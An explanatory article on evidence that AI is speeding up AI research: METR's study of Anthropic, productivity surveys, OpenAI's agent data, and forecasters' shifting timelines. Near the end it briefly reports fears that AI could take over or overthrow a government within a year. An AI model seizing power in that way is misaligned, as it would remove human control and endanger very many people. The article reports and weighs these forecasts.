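According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. Anthropic's staff had earlier reported a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy with employees who had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers this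 very unlikely.

People may also be reporting how fast they work rather than how much their work is worth. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median self-reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4-fold to twofold in value. For example, someone who makes a chart in three minutes instead of an hour has worked 20 times as fast, but might never have made the chart without AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered an experiment METR had run the year before.

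In that experiment, 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") reports that the programmers expected AI to speed them up by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had sped them up by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

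That result describes the tools of early 2025 and no longer describes AI's effect on programmers. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said its new data suggested that more recent models speed developers up. By then the experiment had become hard to run, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A METR update (2026) concludes that the second study was missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so its estimate of the speedup was probably too low.

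In 2025, programmers thought they were about 1.5 times as fast as they really were. That is still a reason to distrust self-reported gains, but an error of the same size would change little here. It would reduce the twelvefold gain to eightfold, making the 20-week project 1.78 times as fast instead of 1.85.

Code output can be measured without self-reports, but it is an imperfect measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that a researcher's output more than doubled. If code has a weight of one-third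 in the formula economists use most and nothing else changes, eight times as much code doubles research output. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, output rises only about 1.6-fold. Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with him.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI published its internal data two months before METR's study. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

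By mid-August, coding agents at OpenAI were running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. Researchers don't pay for this themselves, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its customer prices, so these sums are better evidence of how much researchers use the agents than of how much the agents help.

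A more convincing sign is that OpenAI's researchers asked one another for help less often. Posts fell in one of the main channels where they seek technical support, and one team stopped holding regular sessions to fix broken experiments. This evidence doesn't depend on researchers' judgments of their own productivity. But it concerns troubleshooting, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its usage figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

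The agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but researchers still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Using OpenAI's data, Ramez Naam finds that the agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview had managed four-hour tasks at the same success rate on METR's tests. Different companies built the models, but much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. METR writes out its tasks carefully so that a computer can score them, while researchers often give an agent a vague request in the middle of a complicated project.

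Naam sees this as a reason to doubt that AI is close to running research alone, and he is probably right. An agent that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish a 20-step project without a mistake about once in 87 attempts. But an unreliable agent can still save a lot of time when a person checks its work. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours, the agent succeeds half the time, and instructing it and checking the result takes half an hour. The researcher then spends an average of 3.5 hours per task, including redoing the failures, and so works 1.7 times as fast. Naam's low figure is therefore compatible with METR's finding that AI has greatly sped up research.

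Anthropic estimates that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from 1 per cent in March. This estimate supports the same conclusion. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For research to go 1.7 times as fast, people would also have to do the remaining work about a quarter faster. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

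Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the company's data, in which Claude leads internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year. Extrapolations like this depend heavily on which curve is used. A straight line through the figures for March and August reaches 90 per cent in September 2027, while the S-shaped curve that often describes the spread of new technology reaches it around the start of 2027.

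### One doubling and the next

METR's study is good evidence that the feedback loop exists, since AI now speeds up AI development enough to affect a company's overall pace. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson could only argue about whether this would happen. But an intelligence explosion requires the acceleration to continue, and a single doubling is consistent with very different futures. The table shows three of them, measured in years of progress at the old pace. For simplicity, it assumes that Anthropic moved at twice the old pace throughout 2026.

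| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace stays at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each gain is half the last | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 7.25 |
| The pace doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

If METR repeated its study in a year with the same proportional margin of error, it could distinguish a pace of 4 from a pace of 2, but not 2.5 from 2.

Even a pace of 4 in 2027 wouldn't prove that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The pace can double with r below 1 if people's share of the work falls from a half to a quarter. That kind of acceleration fades only when few tasks remain for AI to take over. Anthropic is also still adding chips and staff, and a self-sustaining loop would have to keep speeding up without those additions. METR's average for one year can't show whether the company has reached Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for such a loop, because the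 threshold depends on how much each further gain in capability adds to research.

METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis.

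OpenAI's data offer slight evidence that compute is scarce. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting. If that is typical, AI researchers with more ideas would mostly add to the experiments waiting for compute, unless they also chose better experiments or made each one use less compute.

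### How forecasters reacted

Many of the people who follow this question most closely had expected less acceleration. METR's team thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress had depended on adding compute. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These expectations also rested on an abstract model, in which frictions would keep the feedback loop weak.

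The AI Futures Project responded within a week. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The team roughly defines its arrival as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They warned that their modelling, published quickly, might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

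Paul Christiano's change of view is more striking because he had long argued for a gradual takeoff. He now sits on OpenAI's board. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people, or someone or something will overthrow the government. In Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano also expects very rapid progress very soon and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If AI took over within a year, his older prediction that world output would double in four years before it doubled in one would probably never come true.

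Anthropic's safety policy requires it to watch for the point at which progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, judged from the public evidence that Anthropic had already met it (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would be a steeper version of the table's last row, and METR's data can't yet distinguish it from the other rows.

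Others thought the reaction had gone too far. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default outcome. He also thinks they should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same trend. But the companies had a stake in those claims, and METR's study was the first detailed outside check on them, so giving the study more weight was reasonable.

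Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who objected that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The magazine adds that most people who worry about extreme risks think they are more likely a few years away than a few months. The alarmed forecasts shouldn't count as independent evidence, because they come from a small community that had just read the same redacted report. If the true speed-up is a factor of 1.3, which wouldn't surprise METR, it is no more than Greenblatt had already thought possible, and much of November's alarm was an overreaction.
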